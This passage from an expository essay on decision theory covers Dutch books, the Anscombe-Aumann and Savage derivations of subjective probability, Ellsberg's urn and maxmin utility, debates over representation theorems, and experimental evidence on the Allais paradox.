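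If $B$ is $A$ itself, the axiom requires some mixture of $A$ with something worse to be strictly better than $A$. But Li proves that $A$ is strictly better than every such mixture. So only an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy his axioms, and his existence theorem, as printed, applies only to such an agent. Requiring $A \succ B \succ C$, as Jensen did, fixes the problem. The classical theorem and the continuity axiom in the Isabelle proof are not affected.

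Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026) caught a similar problem in later Lean work, *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, which formalizes part of the theory of additive utility, where the value of an option is a sum over its components. One of their first conditions was too strong because it required a fixed difference in utility to equal any difference one chose, and a simple example in Lean revealed the fault. They also say explicitly that a clean audit has limits. Their theorem that certain preferences maximize average utility takes the difficult half, from the axioms to the utility function, as a named assumption, and the audit confirms only that the theorem depends on no further assumptions.

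## Where the probabilities come from

The von Neumann-Morgenstern proof takes lists of probabilities as given and doesn't explain how the agent got them. This works well for casino games but less well for decisions such as whether to attempt a dangerous summit, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The outcome depends on the weather, and the theorem doesn't establish that attempting the summit is a lottery with given probabilities. Even with good weather statistics for the region, the mountaineer has to judge how far to trust the records and whether they apply to that day.

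*Risk* is uncertainty with known probabilities, and *ambiguity* is uncertainty without them. The theorem covers only risk. It therefore can't show that an agent in an unfamiliar situation should have any probabilities, let alone weight outcomes by them.

The economist John Maynard Keynes held that evidence settles how probable a storm is, because logical relations of probability connect propositions and people can in some sense perceive them. In a 1926 passage that appears in *The subjective theory*, Frank Ramsey replied that he perceived no such relations. He suspected that others didn't either, since they agreed so little about which relation held between any two propositions. The HET Website makes a similar point with a horse race, where spectators who are about equally ignorant of the horses still bet on different ones. Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently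 proposed to infer each person's probabilities from the bets she would make. They then had to explain why these numbers should obey the laws of probability.

### Two bets on the weather

De Finetti took a person's degree of belief in an event to be the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays \$1 if the event happens. Suppose her price is 60 cents for a ticket on rain tomorrow and 50 cents for a ticket on a dry day, and a bookmaker sells her both.

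| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought for \$0.60 | +\$0.40 | −\$0.60 |
| Ticket on a dry day, bought for \$0.50 | −\$0.50 | +\$0.50 |
| Total | −\$0.10 | −\$0.10 |

She loses 10 cents whatever the weather. If her prices were 60 and 30 cents, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for 90 cents and collect a dollar. She avoids a sure loss only if her prices add up to a dollar. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a *Dutch book*, and one exists for every other violation of the laws of probability too. Conversely, if her prices obey those laws, each ticket has an expected gain of zero at her price. So does any package of tickets, which means it can't lose money in every case.

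The argument assumes that a package of tickets is worth the sum of the values of the tickets in it. With large stakes this is often false. A cautious person might pay at most \$400 for a ticket that pays \$1,000 if it rains, and at most \$400 for one that pays \$1,000 if it doesn't, yet value the pair at exactly \$1,000. The assumption is more reasonable for small stakes, but it supplies much of the conclusion. Any gamble on the weather is a package of tickets, so a person who values packages by adding up ticket prices already values gambles by a weighted average, with her prices as the weights.

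De Finetti also assumed that she has a single price for buying and selling. Someone who would pay at most 20 cents for a ticket but would not sell it for less than 45 has no such price. His argument shows what such prices must be like if she has them, but it doesn't show that she must have them.

### Horses and roulette wheels

In 1963 the statistician Frank Anscombe and the game theorist Robert Aumann derived probabilities from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. According to *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos 2023), Anscombe and Aumann's new idea was to use known probabilities to measure unknown ones. For example, an agent who can't look up the chance that a horse will win can compare a bet on the horse with a bet on a roulette wheel, whose odds she knows.

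The construction starts with a finite set of *states*, such as the possible winners of a race. An *act* assigns a roulette lottery to each state, and the agent plays that lottery if the state occurs. A ticket on a horse named Ajax is the act that pays the prize if Ajax wins and nothing otherwise. An ordinary lottery is the act that assigns that lottery to every state. Mixing two acts $f$ and $h$ state by state gives the act $\alpha f + (1-\alpha)h$, which yields the lottery $\alpha f(s) + (1-\alpha)h(s)$ in state $s$.

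In the version that has become standard, due to Peter Fishburn (1970), the agent's preferences over acts must satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, just as preferences over lotteries did. There are two additions:

- *Monotonicity*: if, for every state, the lottery that $f$ yields is at least as good as the one that $g$ yields, then $f$ is at least as good as $g$.
- *Non-triviality*: the agent strictly prefers some act to some other.

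Anscombe and Aumann also assumed explicitly that she doesn't care whether the wheel spins before or after the race. This assumption is implicit in Fishburn's way of mixing acts.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are a probability function $P$ on the states and a non-constant utility function $u$ such that

$$f \succsim g \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s)),$$

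where $u(f(s))$ is the expected utility of the lottery $f(s)$. The function $P$ is unique, and $u$ is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

Suppose Ajax, Bella and Comet are in a race, and a ticket on a horse pays a prize if that horse wins. The prize has a utility of 1, and getting nothing has a utility of 0. An agent is indifferent between a ticket on Ajax and a 0.5 chance of the prize on the wheel, and between a ticket on Bella and a 0.3 chance. These numbers are her probabilities that each horse wins. Nothing assumed so far requires her number for Comet to be 0.2, the value that would make the three sum to 1.

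To see why, suppose a wheel with three equal sectors decides which of the three tickets she gets. Whichever horse wins, she has a 1/3 chance of holding the ticket on it, so the arrangement is exactly as good as an ordinary 1/3 chance of the prize and has a value of 1/3. By independence, its value is also the average of the three tickets' values. Those values therefore add up to 1, so the ticket on Comet must be worth 0.2.

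The same method gives the value of more complicated acts. Take an act that gives a 0.6 chance of the prize if Ajax wins, 0.9 if Bella wins and none if Comet wins. Mixing it half and half with nothing reduces these chances to 0.3, 0.45 and 0. A wheel that awards the ticket on Ajax with probability 0.3, the ticket on Bella with probability 0.45 and nothing otherwise gives the same chances in every state. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the wheel's value is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.285. The original act is worth twice as much, 0.57, which equals its expected utility under her probabilities, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9. No other probabilities would fit her preferences, because they would give some ticket a different value from the wheel she finds equally good.

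An agent needs only one source of uncertainty with known chances, such as a fair coin that she can toss as often as she likes, to measure her probabilities for other uncertain events. Bastianello and Vergopoulos show that she can do this without utilities. They consider bets with two possible outcomes, where an unknown state and a device with known chances together determine which outcome she gets, and they derive a probability for the unknown states from two axioms. Under the first, she is indifferent between two bets if she is indifferent between them in every unknown state. Under the second, she can replace an event in a larger bet with a device event that is equally good to bet on, provided the device's events are independent of each other.

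The derivation still won't persuade anyone who doubts the independence axiom. In the race, the three numbers add up to 1 only because independence makes a random choice among the tickets worth the average of their values.

### Savage's acts

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived probabilities without relying on a device whose probabilities are already given, such as a roulette wheel. His acts assign an outcome, rather than a lottery, to each state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates such acts with a cook deciding whether to crack one more egg into an omelet. Cracking it yields a large omelet in states where the egg is fresh and a ruined one where it is rotten. An *event* is a set of states, such as those in which the egg is fresh.

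Savage's counterpart of independence is the *sure-thing principle*. Write $f_E h$ for the act that agrees with $f$ if event $E$ happens and with $h$ if it doesn't. Then for all acts $f$, $g$, $h$ and $j$ and every event $E$,

$$f_E h \succsim g_E h \quad\text{if and only if}\quad f_E j \succsim g_E j.$$

If two acts have the same outcomes outside $E$, the agent may ignore those outcomes when she compares the acts. Replacing $h$ with $j$ changes those outcomes in the same way for both acts, so it can't change which she prefers.

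Savage defined comparative belief by preference. An agent finds $E$ at least as likely as $F$ if she likes a bet that pays a good prize on $E$ at least as much as one that pays the same prize on $F$. This definition makes sense only if the size of the prize doesn't affect which event she would rather bet on, and she ranks outcomes the same way in every state that she doesn't rule out, so Savage made both conditions axioms. He also required that her preferences be complete and transitive, and that she prefer some outcome to another, since a person who is indifferent between all outcomes reveals nothing about her beliefs.

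These axioms yield only an ordering of events by likelihood. To get numbers, Savage added an axiom that resembles continuity. It requires that if $g$ is better than $f$, the states can be divided into finitely many events so small that changing either act to any outcome on any one of them leaves $g$ better. This requires events of arbitrarily small probability, which long sequences of coin tosses could supply. Exactly one probability function then matches the agent's comparative beliefs, and Savage could use the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to get the utilities.

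Savage's theorem does not assume any probabilities at the start, but it requires preferences over some acts that no one could perform. Suppose someone is choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so to keep her ranking of outcomes the same in every state, the outcomes must include the weather, as in "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's acts include every assignment of outcomes to states, so she must also have a preference about an impossible act that yields this outcome when the weather is cold.

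The sure-thing principle also makes sense only if the agent's choice doesn't affect which state occurs. A smoker might naturally treat the possible lengths of her life as the states, but smoking changes their probabilities, so she would have to use something like how her body tends to react to smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing such states already requires knowing what she believes about causes and effects, although the theory was supposed to let us infer her beliefs from her preferences. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define belief by choice, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know which preferences are consistent.

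Ramsey sketched a derivation of this kind before Savage, in 1926. It yields both probabilities and utilities, but he didn't publish a full proof. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided Savage's impossible acts by treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. The desirability of a proposition $p$ is then the average desirability of the ways it could be true, $\sum_i \mathrm{Des}(p_i)\,P(p_i \mid p)$, so the probabilities of what follows can depend on the act. Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory, but the probabilities it yields needn't be unique. Two probability functions can fit the same preferences and disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. The philosopher James Joyce thinks this is right, since only unreasonably strong conditions on preference would fix a person's beliefs completely.

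A different way to reduce the demands is to give up expected utility but keep the probabilities. According to *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (1992), the classical derivations all relied on some form of independence. The paper derives a unique probability function from weaker axioms, which allow an agent to have ordinary probabilistic beliefs without ranking options by expected utility.

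### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which many people seem to have no probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and each of four bets pays \$100 if the ball is one of certain colors.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | \$100 | \$0 | \$0 |
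| II | \$0 | \$100 | \$0 |
| III | \$100 | \$0 | \$100 |
| IV | \$0 | \$100 | \$100 |

Many people prefer I to II because they know that 30 balls win with I, while possibly none win with II. They also prefer IV to III because they know that 60 balls win with IV.

No probability function fits both preferences. Suppose the agent maximizes expected utility and prefers having \$100 to having nothing. If she prefers I to II, then $P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black})$. If she prefers IV to III, then

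$$P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow}),$$

and so $P(\text{black}) > P(\text{red})$. Bernoulli's remedy of a curved utility for money doesn't help, because each bet pays either \$100 or nothing. The preferences violate the sure-thing principle directly. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and changing that shared payment from nothing to \$100 turns them into III and IV.

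Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that permits these choices. The agent has a set $\mathcal{C}$ of probability functions instead of one, and values each act by its lowest expected utility over the set:

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

Suppose she considers every proportion with between 20 and 40 black balls. If \$100 has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, bet I is worth 30/90 and bet II only 20/90, since there may be only 20 black balls. Bet IV is worth 60/90. Bet III is worth 50/90, because as many as 40 balls may be black and lose. She therefore prefers I to II and IV to III. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains a single probability function, the rule is the same as maximizing expected utility.

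One argument for this *maxmin* rule is that it fits the agent's evidence. She knows that a third of the balls are red but has no such information about black, and assigning each color a single probability hides that difference. She can also gain from hedging in a way that expected utility doesn't allow. A ticket on black and a ticket on yellow are each worth 20/90 to her. If she draws the ball and then tosses a fair coin to decide which ticket counts, she has a 1/3 chance of winning however many of the 60 balls are black. The hedge is therefore worth 30/90, more than either ticket. Schmeidler defined ambiguity aversion as a willingness to hedge, meaning that if $f$ and $g$ are equally good, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. As Bastianello and Vergopoulos explain, he applied independence only to acts that can't hedge each other because they never vary in opposite directions.

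A bookmaker also can't make a Dutch book against her if she considers each bet separately. She would pay up to about 22 cents for a \$1 ticket on black and wouldn't sell one for less than about 44. Every trade she accepts has an expected gain of at least zero under every probability function in her set. The same is true of any package of these trades, so no package can lose money on every possible draw.

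The rule's pessimism is harder to defend. If the agent thinks there may be no black balls, she values a ticket that pays a million dollars on black at nothing and would rather have one dollar. She can avoid this by excluding extreme proportions, but then her choice of 20 and 40 as limits is open to question. A critic could add that the evidence favors neither black nor yellow, which is a reason to assign each a probability of 1/3 and be indifferent between I and II.

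Also in 1961, Howard Raiffa raised an objection that doesn't depend on any choice of probabilities. A fair coin decides which pair of bets the agent faces, I and II on heads or III and IV on tails. She prefers I to II and IV to III, so she plans to take I on heads and IV on tails. The opposite plan is to take II on heads and III on tails. If the ball is red, her plan wins only on heads and the opposite plan only on tails. If it is black, these results are reversed. If it is yellow, both plans win only on tails. Both plans therefore give an even chance of \$100 whatever the color, yet she prefers her own choice to the opposite one after either result of the toss.

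The maxmin rule ranks the two plans equally before the toss, since each guarantees an even chance of winning. She cares which bet she holds only after the toss, and someone can exploit this if she doesn't look ahead. She starts with her own plan and accepts a dollar to swap it for the opposite one. Once the coin has landed, she pays two dollars to switch back, so she has lost a dollar overall, whichever ball is drawn. She can avoid the loss by foreseeing the second trade or by sticking to a plan. A defender of the rule still has to explain why a preference is reasonable if she would be wise to bind herself against it. But anyone who rejects the rule has to explain why she should pretend to know more about the urn than she does.

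The agent could instead prefer one act to another only if the first has a higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. She would then prefer neither I nor II, because there may be more or fewer black balls than red ones. This rule doesn't require her to expect the worst, but it gives up completeness.

### What a representation proves

An agent who satisfies all of Savage's axioms may still not have the beliefs that his theorem assigns to her. Savage proved that only one probability function fits her preferences, assuming that she maximizes expected utility. Lyle Zynda showed in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that without this assumption, her preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

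Zynda's construction is simple. Suppose an agent has probability $p(E)$ for each event. Describe her instead by $c(E) = 9p(E) + 1$, so that 1 stands for impossibility and 10 for certainty. If her probability of rain is 0.4, her new numbers for rain and a dry day are 4.6 and 6.4, which add up to 11 rather than 10. Subtracting 1 from each number before weighting the utilities gives

$$\sum_E \left(c(E) - 1\right)u(f_E) = 9 \sum_E p(E)\,u(f_E),$$

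where $f_E$ is the outcome of act $f$ if $E$ happens. The new rule ranks all acts as expected utility does. If preferences are our only evidence, why should we say that she has the probabilities and averages by them?

One reply is that the two descriptions differ only in notation, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The philosopher Alan Hájek answered that probabilism, the view that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, is about probability functions as mathematicians define them, and that Zynda's function isn't one. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* points out that this doesn't settle the matter, because beliefs are states of a person, and even if a probability function represents them accurately, another function may do so just as well. The paper counts $10p$, $9p + 1$ and $10^p$ as mere changes of notation for $p$. With $10^p$, one multiplies instead of adding,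 but the structure is the same.

This seems right about Zynda's example, but other examples are harder to dismiss. Suppose a woman bets on rain just as someone with a probability of 0.49 would. She may be 49 percent confident and weight the prize by 0.49, or she may be 70 percent confident and, out of caution, weight it by the square of her confidence. If her degree of belief in every event is the square root of the probability that Savage's theorem assigns it, and she squares it when she chooses, she will have the same preferences as someone who believes to the degree of those probabilities and weights prizes by them directly. Her choices therefore can't reveal that her degrees of belief don't add up as probabilities must.

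A person's utilities can also make it impossible to infer her beliefs from her preferences. Someone who finds \$100 if it rains as good as \$100 if it stays dry may think rain and dry weather equally likely and money equally useful in both. Or she may think rain half as likely as dry weather but money twice as useful when it rains. Probability times utility is then still equal for the two prizes (1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1), so her preferences are the same either way. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* treats both kinds of difference as psychologically real, even though preferences can't reveal them. Constructivists disagree because they think probabilities only describe patterns in preference, so two descriptions of the same preferences can't conflict.

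Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object more generally that an agent whom we can represent as maximizing expected utility may be doing something else, just as we can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic though it isn't a teller. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet still prefers and chooses what keeps her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

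The gap matters most when someone uses a representation theorem to argue for how we ought to choose. They reason that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, that anyone whose preferences satisfy them can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and that we therefore ought to maximize expected utility. But the premises support only the conclusion that we ought to be representable that way. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, Jones has a glass of old malt whisky in front of him, and drinking it has the highest expected utility given his actual beliefs and desires. He pours it down the sink. If his preferences as a whole match those of some consistent puritan, he has violated none of the axioms.

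An advocate of the argument could close the gap by claiming that whenever preferences satisfy the axioms, the theorem's probabilities and utilities are the agent's real beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this claim doesn't help the argument, whether it is meant as psychology or as a definition. As psychology, it has no evidence behind it, since actual people's preferences regularly violate the axioms and nobody has observed how the minds of perfectly consistent agents work. For example, many shoppers will cross town to save \$10 on \$50 of groceries but not on a \$2,295 computer. As a definition of belief and desire, the claim is true by definition, but it makes the advice to maximize expected utility empty, because anyone who has beliefs and desires in this sense already follows the advice, and it doesn't apply to anyone else.

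The philosopher David Christensen agrees that the claim about real beliefs fails, and replaces it with a norm. If a person is more confident of $B$ than of $A$, she ought to prefer staking a prize on $B$. Together with the preference axioms, this norm is supposed to show that her degrees of belief ought to be probabilities. But it constrains only their order. Meacham and Weisberg replace each probability $p$ below 1 with $1/(1-p) - 2$ and assign infinity to certainty. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes 8. These numbers put events in the same order as the probabilities do, so they meet Christensen's norm, but they aren't probabilities. Even if his argument worked, it would tell Jones what sort of beliefs to have, but not whether to drink the whisky.

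Zynda responds that a person really does think some things more likely than others, such as rain more likely than snow, but that the sizes of the numbers don't describe any fact about her. We can then require only that her comparisons obey non-numerical versions of the laws of probability. For example, if she thinks $A$ more likely than $B$, she must think "$A$ or $C$" more likely than "$B$ or $C$" whenever $C$ is incompatible with both. Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much, because we couldn't say that she thinks rain *much* more likely than snow, or that she is more confident of rain than her neighbor is. Such facts help to explain how long people deliberate and what they are willing to assert. Meacham and Weisberg also find the comparative laws more plausible than the preference axioms, which leaves little point in deriving the laws from the axioms.

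Meacham and Weisberg argue that saying people ought to act *as if* they maximized expected utility only repeats the demand that their preferences satisfy the axioms, which the argument assumed at the start. They are right that the theorem adds no justification here, though it does add information. Few people who accept the axioms one by one would notice that together they rule out any special concern about the worst case. Someone who finds that consequence unacceptable can just as well reject an axiom.

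Jones fails at instrumental rationality even though his preferences are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a puzzle for expected utility theory, which seems to require both consistent preferences and preferring the means to one's ends, while the representation theorems make these look like one requirement. Meacham and Weisberg suggest arguing for maximizing expected utility as one argues for a principle in ethics, by weighing its advantages and disadvantages and comparing its verdicts with considered judgments about cases.

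## Independence and the Allais choices

The usual defense of independence, which Samuelson came to prefer, starts from the fact that a lottery yields only one of its prizes. Suppose a guest will have wine with a meal. She may prefer red with steak and white with fish, because she has the food and the wine together. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets a glass of wine or a meal. If she gets the wine, she won't have a meal with it. Changing the possible meal from steak to fish therefore seems to give her no reason to change her preference between red and white.

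The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the underlying assumption separability, meaning that what an outcome in one state of the world adds to an option's value doesn't depend on its outcomes in other states. Savage's sure-thing principle applies the same idea to events without given probabilities.

Separability also explains why probabilities become weights. If a 0.1 chance of a prize adds the same amount of value to a lottery whatever else is in it, then the lottery's value is a sum of such amounts. A 0.2 chance of the prize is two 0.1 chances of it, so it must add twice as much. The amount added is therefore proportional to the prize's probability, and the constant of proportionality is the prize's utility.

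The guest's example shows that prizes in a lottery can't complement each other as food and wine do. But she is choosing between whole lotteries, and a lottery may have features that none of its branches has, such as a guaranteed minimum or a wide spread. Defenders and critics of independence agree that only one branch will happen. A defender will say that once the coin has landed, nothing is left of the guarantee except perhaps a feeling, which belongs in the description of the outcome. A critic can reply that she has to choose before it lands, and that it is reasonable to want a guarantee from a means to one's ends.

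### The long run

Another argument for averaging relies on the law of large numbers instead of axioms. If someone faces the same choice many times with independent results, as a casino does, and always takes the option with the higher expected value, she will almost certainly end up ahead of someone who always takes the other. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in a handbook chapter also called *Decision Theory*, writes that this argument was once a central justification for the rule, but that arguments for the axioms have since replaced it.

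One difficulty, as with the concert ticket, is that some choices come only once. A defender might reply that a life contains many gambles, and that even gambles of different kinds tend to average out if they are independent and none is very large compared with the rest. But the condition on size excludes the decisions for which people most want advice. Someone considering a dangerous operation can't expect good luck in everyday gambles to make up for a bad result.

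Repetition also doesn't help someone who may have to stop. As Buchak notes, one shouldn't risk one's last dollar for an even chance at \$2 if losing it means going without food. The problem remains even when the odds are favorable. Suppose each round wins a dollar with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4, and the player must stop when she is broke. The expected gain is 20 cents a round, but a player who starts with one dollar will eventually go broke with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. If she starts with ten dollars, the probability is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 percent.

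The argument is weakest for gambles that multiply wealth. Suppose a woman flips a fair coin each round, and her wealth rises by 50 percent on heads and falls by 40 percent on tails. Her expected wealth grows by 5 percent a round, so if she starts with \$100, it is about \$13,150 after 100 rounds. But one head and one tail multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 50 of each she has about 52 cents, and her chance of finishing with more than \$100 is only about 14 percent. The law of large numbers applies here to the logarithms of the multipliers, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Their average is negative, so if she plays long enough she will almost certainly lose nearly everything.

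The near-certain loss doesn't by itself support Bernoulli's logarithm. If her utility really is proportional to money, she maximizes expected utility by continuing to play, because a tiny chance of an enormous fortune outweighs that loss. The law of large numbers shows which result is nearly certain, but not whether she should plan for that result or for an average dominated by a few very lucky sequences. The long-run argument was supposed to settle that question.

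### Two choices that don't fit

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people's preferences conflict with independence. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs; later experimenters used \$1 million and \$5 million. Each option can be pictured as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
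| A | \$1 million | \$1 million | \$1 million |
| B | \$0 | \$5 million | \$1 million |
| C | \$1 million | \$1 million | \$0 |
| D | \$0 | \$5 million | \$0 |

Many people choose A over B because they would rather have a sure million than run even a 1 percent risk of getting nothing. They also choose D over C, because an 11 percent chance and a 10 percent chance seem almost the same and D's prize is five times as large.

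No utilities fit both preferences. Write $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ for the utilities of nothing, \$1 million and \$5 million. If A is better than B, then

$$u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.89\,u_1 + 0.01\,u_0$$

$$0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0$$

$$0.11\,u_1 + 0.89\,u_0 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.90\,u_0.$$

Subtracting $0.89\,u_1$ from both sides gives the second line, and adding $0.89\,u_0$ gives the third, which means that C is better than D. This holds for any utilities, so diminishing returns to money can't explain the choices.

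In the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Under independence, that column should not affect either preference, and without it the two choices are identical. Savage first chose A and D, then rewrote the options as tickets in this way and concluded that he had made a mistake. Someone who still prefers A and D after seeing the table can answer that the last column matters because it makes A a guarantee.

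Allais also described a simpler pattern, now known as the *common-ratio effect*. In one example, the first choice is between 3,000 for certain and a 0.8 chance of 4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a second choice, between a 0.25 chance of 3,000 and a 0.2 chance of 4,000. Each new option is a mixture that gives the old option with probability 1/4 and nothing with probability 3/4. By independence, anyone who prefers the sure 3,000 must also prefer the 0.25 chance of 3,000, but many people switch to the 0.2 chance of 4,000.

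The choices alone don't show which axiom has failed. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points to an analysis by the philosopher Isaac Levi in which completeness fails rather than independence. If a person can't compare the options in either pair, she may pick A in one case and D in the other without preferring either to its alternative, so her choices don't violate independence.

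### How common the pattern is

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, reported results for both patterns, using hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds.

| Safer option | Riskier option | Respondents | Chose the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 for certain | 0.33 chance of 2,500, 0.66 chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 72 | 82% |
| 0.34 chance of 2,400 | 0.33 chance of 2,500 | 72 | 17% |
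| 3,000 for certain | 0.80 chance of 4,000 | 95 | 80% |
| 0.25 chance of 3,000 | 0.20 chance of 4,000 | 95 | 35% |

According to Helzner, a large-scale replication by Ruggeri and colleagues in 2020 confirmed the patterns. But how often they appear depends heavily on experimental design. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies of Allais's first pair of choices and judged the finding "fragile".

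People's choices depend on the size of the prizes and whether they are real. In the accepted manuscript, which covers 83 experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues found that with hypothetical prizes people chose A and D about three times as often as the opposite combination, B and C. With real money, B and C was slightly more common than A and D. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012) offered students a top prize of about \$28 in real money, and only 6 of 74 violated expected utility in either direction. This result supports independence less than it seems to, since nearly everyone may have found the riskier option much better in both choices.

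The way the gambles are presented also affects people's choices. When John Conlisk (1989) described the options as plain probabilities, 44 percent of people chose A and D and 7 percent chose B and C. When he presented the same gambles in three steps, 11 percent chose A and D and 17 percent chose B and C. This fits Savage's experience and suggests that many people who violate independence haven't noticed that the two choices share a branch.

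The pattern can reverse. Allais's option B takes 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize and moves ten to the top prize and one to nothing. When experimenters split the moved probability about evenly between the top prize and nothing, B and C often becomes the more common violation. In one such experiment by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2016), 56 percent chose B and C and 3 percent chose A and D. Choosing B and C also violates independence, so the reversal is evidence against a general attraction to certainty rather than evidence for expected utility. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) also found little sign of such an attraction, and their experiments instead supported an aversion to receiving nothing.

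Another reason researchers disagree about the common-ratio effect is that people don't always choose the same way twice. Suppose a woman maximizes expected utility but makes random errors, and takes the sure 3,000 over the gamble 80 percent of the time. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. If her errors stay the same size, she will choose the 0.25 chance of 3,000 perhaps only 58 percent of the time. The drop from 80 to 58 percent will look like a common-ratio effect, even though her underlying preferences satisfy independence.

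McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) therefore asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations are also a biased test under common models of error. They recommend counting an effect only when the majority changes sides, because such errors can make a preference look weaker but can't reverse it. By an earlier survey's count, 78 percent of 143 studies showed a common-ratio effect. By the stricter test, 41 percent show the effect and 7 percent show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, the effect and its reverse each appear 10 percent of the time, which Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute partly to the choice of prizes and probabilities.

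Even the stricter test can mislead when applied to a group. Suppose 70 percent of a group are like the woman above, while the other 30 percent like the gamble so much that they always take it in the first choice and take it nine times in ten in the second. Then 56 percent of the group take the safer option in the first choice and 44 percent take it in the second, though errors explain the whole change. Kahneman and Tversky's drop from 80 to 35 percent is larger than such errors should produce. If errors only push each person toward an even split, each person is at least half as likely to take the safer option in the second choice as in the first, so at least 40 percent of the group should have taken it. With 95 respondents, however, the gap between 35 and 40 percent could be luck.

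### What counts as the same outcome

None of these figures shows whether choosing A and D is irrational. Someone could defend the choices without giving up independence by arguing that the table misdescribes the outcomes. If a woman takes B and draws ticket 1, she gets nothing after giving up a sure million, which may feel much worse than getting nothing in a gamble she would probably have lost anyway. The two \$0 entries for ticket 1 then represent different outcomes, and removing the last column no longer makes the two choices identical.

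A little regret can be enough to make someone prefer both A and D. Let \$5 million have a utility of 1, \$1 million a utility of 0.9, and getting nothing a utility of 0 when she hasn't given up a sure million. Option D is worth 0.100 and C is worth 0.099, so she prefers D. Option A is worth 0.9, and B is worth 0.901 plus 0.01 times the utility of getting nothing after giving up the sure million. She prefers A if that utility is below −0.1.

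Regret may not separate the cases so neatly. If she takes D and draws ticket 1, she can see from the table that C would have paid her a million, so she has lost exactly as much as she would have with B. With B, however, she would also have given up a certainty, and the defense works only if she minds that in particular.

It is also unclear where redescription should stop. Someone could defend any violation of independence by saying that \$0 from one lottery is a different outcome from \$0 from another. If every outcome includes the lottery it came from, no two lotteries share a prize, and no choices between them can violate the axiom. The theory is then uninformative, because we can't infer from a person's choice in one situation what she would choose in a slightly different one. She would also have to rank options that, like some of Savage's acts, are impossible. One such option is a lottery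 certain to pay "nothing, from a lottery that would probably have paid a million".

Yet some redescriptions are clearly right. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother with one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either directly. Independence forbids this preference if the only outcomes are "the boy gets it" and "the girl gets it", since a mixture of two equally good options must be as good as each of them. But she wants to be fair, and a child winning the treat in a fair toss is a different outcome from a child getting it through favoritism.

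The philosopher John Broome proposed a rule for telling such cases apart. As Buchak reports it, two outcomes count as distinct exactly when some difference between them would make it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying home to visiting Rome because Rome bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home would be cowardly, so his preferences seem circular. If it is rational to care about cowardice, staying home when the alternative is mountaineering is a different outcome from staying home when the alternative is Rome, and his preferences are not circular.

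Broome's rule allows the mother's coin toss, and it probably allows the Allais choices of someone who would be miserable for years after losing a sure million. It doesn't settle the case of someone who expects no such feelings and simply thinks a guarantee is worth having, because she and the defender of independence already disagree about whether it is rational to care about that.

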